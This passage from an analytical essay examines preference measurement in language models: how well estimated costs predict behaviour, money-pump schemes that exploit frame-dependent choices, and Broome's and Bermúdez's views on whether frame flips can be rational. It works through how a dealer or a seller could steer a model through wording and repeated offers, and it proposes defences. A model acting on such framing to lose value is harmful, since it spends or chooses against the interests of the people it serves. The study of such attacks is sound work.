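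A harder test is whether costs estimated under one prompt predict a model's behaviour under another. Yamin and colleagues gave the models accurate probabilities and used the original costs to predict how much their decisions would improve. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of −0.26. Re-estimating the costs from the new decisions raised the correlation to 0.75, but those costs were fitted to the same behaviour they were meant to explain. The original costs did better at predicting the effect of telling a model which costs to use, with a correlation of 0.56.

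Overall, measured preferences predict behaviour best in situations similar to those where researchers measured them. This supports using them to forecast what advice a model will give, but not yet how hard it will work or what it will do when a prompt contains different information.

### Money pumps and control of the frame

The stamp collector with cyclic preferences loses money because she pays for each swap and ends up where she started. A dealer can also take money this way from someone without cyclic preferences by changing how the swaps are framed.

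The model that picks the contract over the poem 70 percent of the time when asked which task it would rather do also picks the contract 65 percent of the time when asked which it would rather skip, which leaves it with the poem. If the model starts with the poem, the dealer can use the "do" wording and offer to swap it for the contract for a small fee. Once the model accepts, the dealer can use the "skip" wording and offer to swap back for another fee. The model then has its original task and has paid twice. This works even if the model has a perfect ranking within each frame.

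A dealer who can keep asking can also exploit noise in the model's answers. If refusals cost the dealer nothing and the fee is too small to affect the answers, a round trip takes an average of 1/0.7 + 1/0.65, or about three offers, when the dealer uses both wordings. With only the "do" wording, it takes 1/0.7 + 1/0.3, or nearly five. Changing the wording speeds up the exploitation, but the model would lose money even if the wording stayed the same.

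A dealer can also exploit inconsistent prices. The model that gave differences of $10, $10 and $5 should be willing to pay $10 to move from the poem to the contract and another $10 to move from the contract to the program. It should then be willing to trade the program for the poem and $5. The dealer gains $15, even though the model's preferences fit a ranking.

In practice, any of these schemes needs several conditions to hold:

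- The model's choices must take effect, and it must control money or something else of value. Most of the studies so far used hypothetical choices.
- The model must be willing to pay. A forced choice shows which option it picks when both are free, and even a small fee could change the winner of a close pair.
- The model must not notice the pattern. The philosopher Frederic Schick argued in 1986 that someone who sees what the dealer is doing can simply stop trading. A model could do this if it had a record of its earlier trades, but not if each offer came in a fresh conversation.
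- Nobody else must intervene. A spending limit or a ban on reversing recent trades would stop most money pumps.

The dealer also has to know which wordings work, but can probably find out easily for a publicly available model by testing them on a copy beforehand.

A more realistic risk is that someone uses framing to influence a single choice. Suppose a model chooses products for a customer and reads descriptions written by a seller. The seller can test several accurate descriptions of a product and use the one that gets it chosen most often. This works in a single choice without a cycle or a fee, so remembering past trades wouldn't help. A developer could reduce the risk by rewriting all descriptions in a standard form, or by asking the model in several frames and involving a person when its answers differ.

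### Can it be rational to choose differently in another frame?

So far, a flip has counted as a fault whenever the frames were equivalent. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome shows why it can be hard to tell whether two options are the same. He imagines Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly.

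These choices look like a cycle. Maurice could reply that staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountains, since only the second is cowardly. There would then be four outcomes instead of three, and no cycle. But anyone could defend any cycle this way, and transitivity would no longer rule anything out. Broome avoids this by counting two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other.

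We can apply the same principle to frames. A user who mentions the chance of failure may be worried, which could justify more cautious advice. Swapping the order of two options gives no reason to prefer either, so a flip caused by order is still a fault. But the principle depends on a judgement about what it is rational to care about, which can't be derived from the cycle rate or the flip rate.

José Luis Bermúdez goes further in *Frame It Again* (2020), arguing that it can be rational to value one outcome differently under two descriptions, even when the chooser knows they describe the same thing. His main example is Agamemnon, the Greek king who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon prefers obeying the goddess Artemis to failing his people, and prefers failing his people to murdering his daughter. He also knows that obeying Artemis means murdering his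 daughter. Bermúdez argues that both descriptions are accurate and that each brings out real reasons that the other obscures.

The obvious objection is that Agamemnon still has to decide, and once he sees that both descriptions apply to the same act, he should weigh all the reasons together. On this view, looking at a problem through several frames is a good way to deliberate, but the final choice should be the same whichever description he heard last. Bermúdez doubts that there is always a neutral description from which to weigh all the reasons at once. His doubt is plausible for some moral dilemmas, but much less so for a choice between two summaries or two flights.

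His defence also applies only to someone who has considered both frames. In most studies of language models, each conversation contains only one, so a flip can't result from weighing them against each other. Researchers could test this by giving a model both descriptions in one prompt, explaining that they refer to the same options, and asking it to choose. They would need to vary which description came first. If the model made the same choice every time, the original flips probably came from what each description left out. If its choice still followed whichever description came last, Bermúdez's argument would not justify it.
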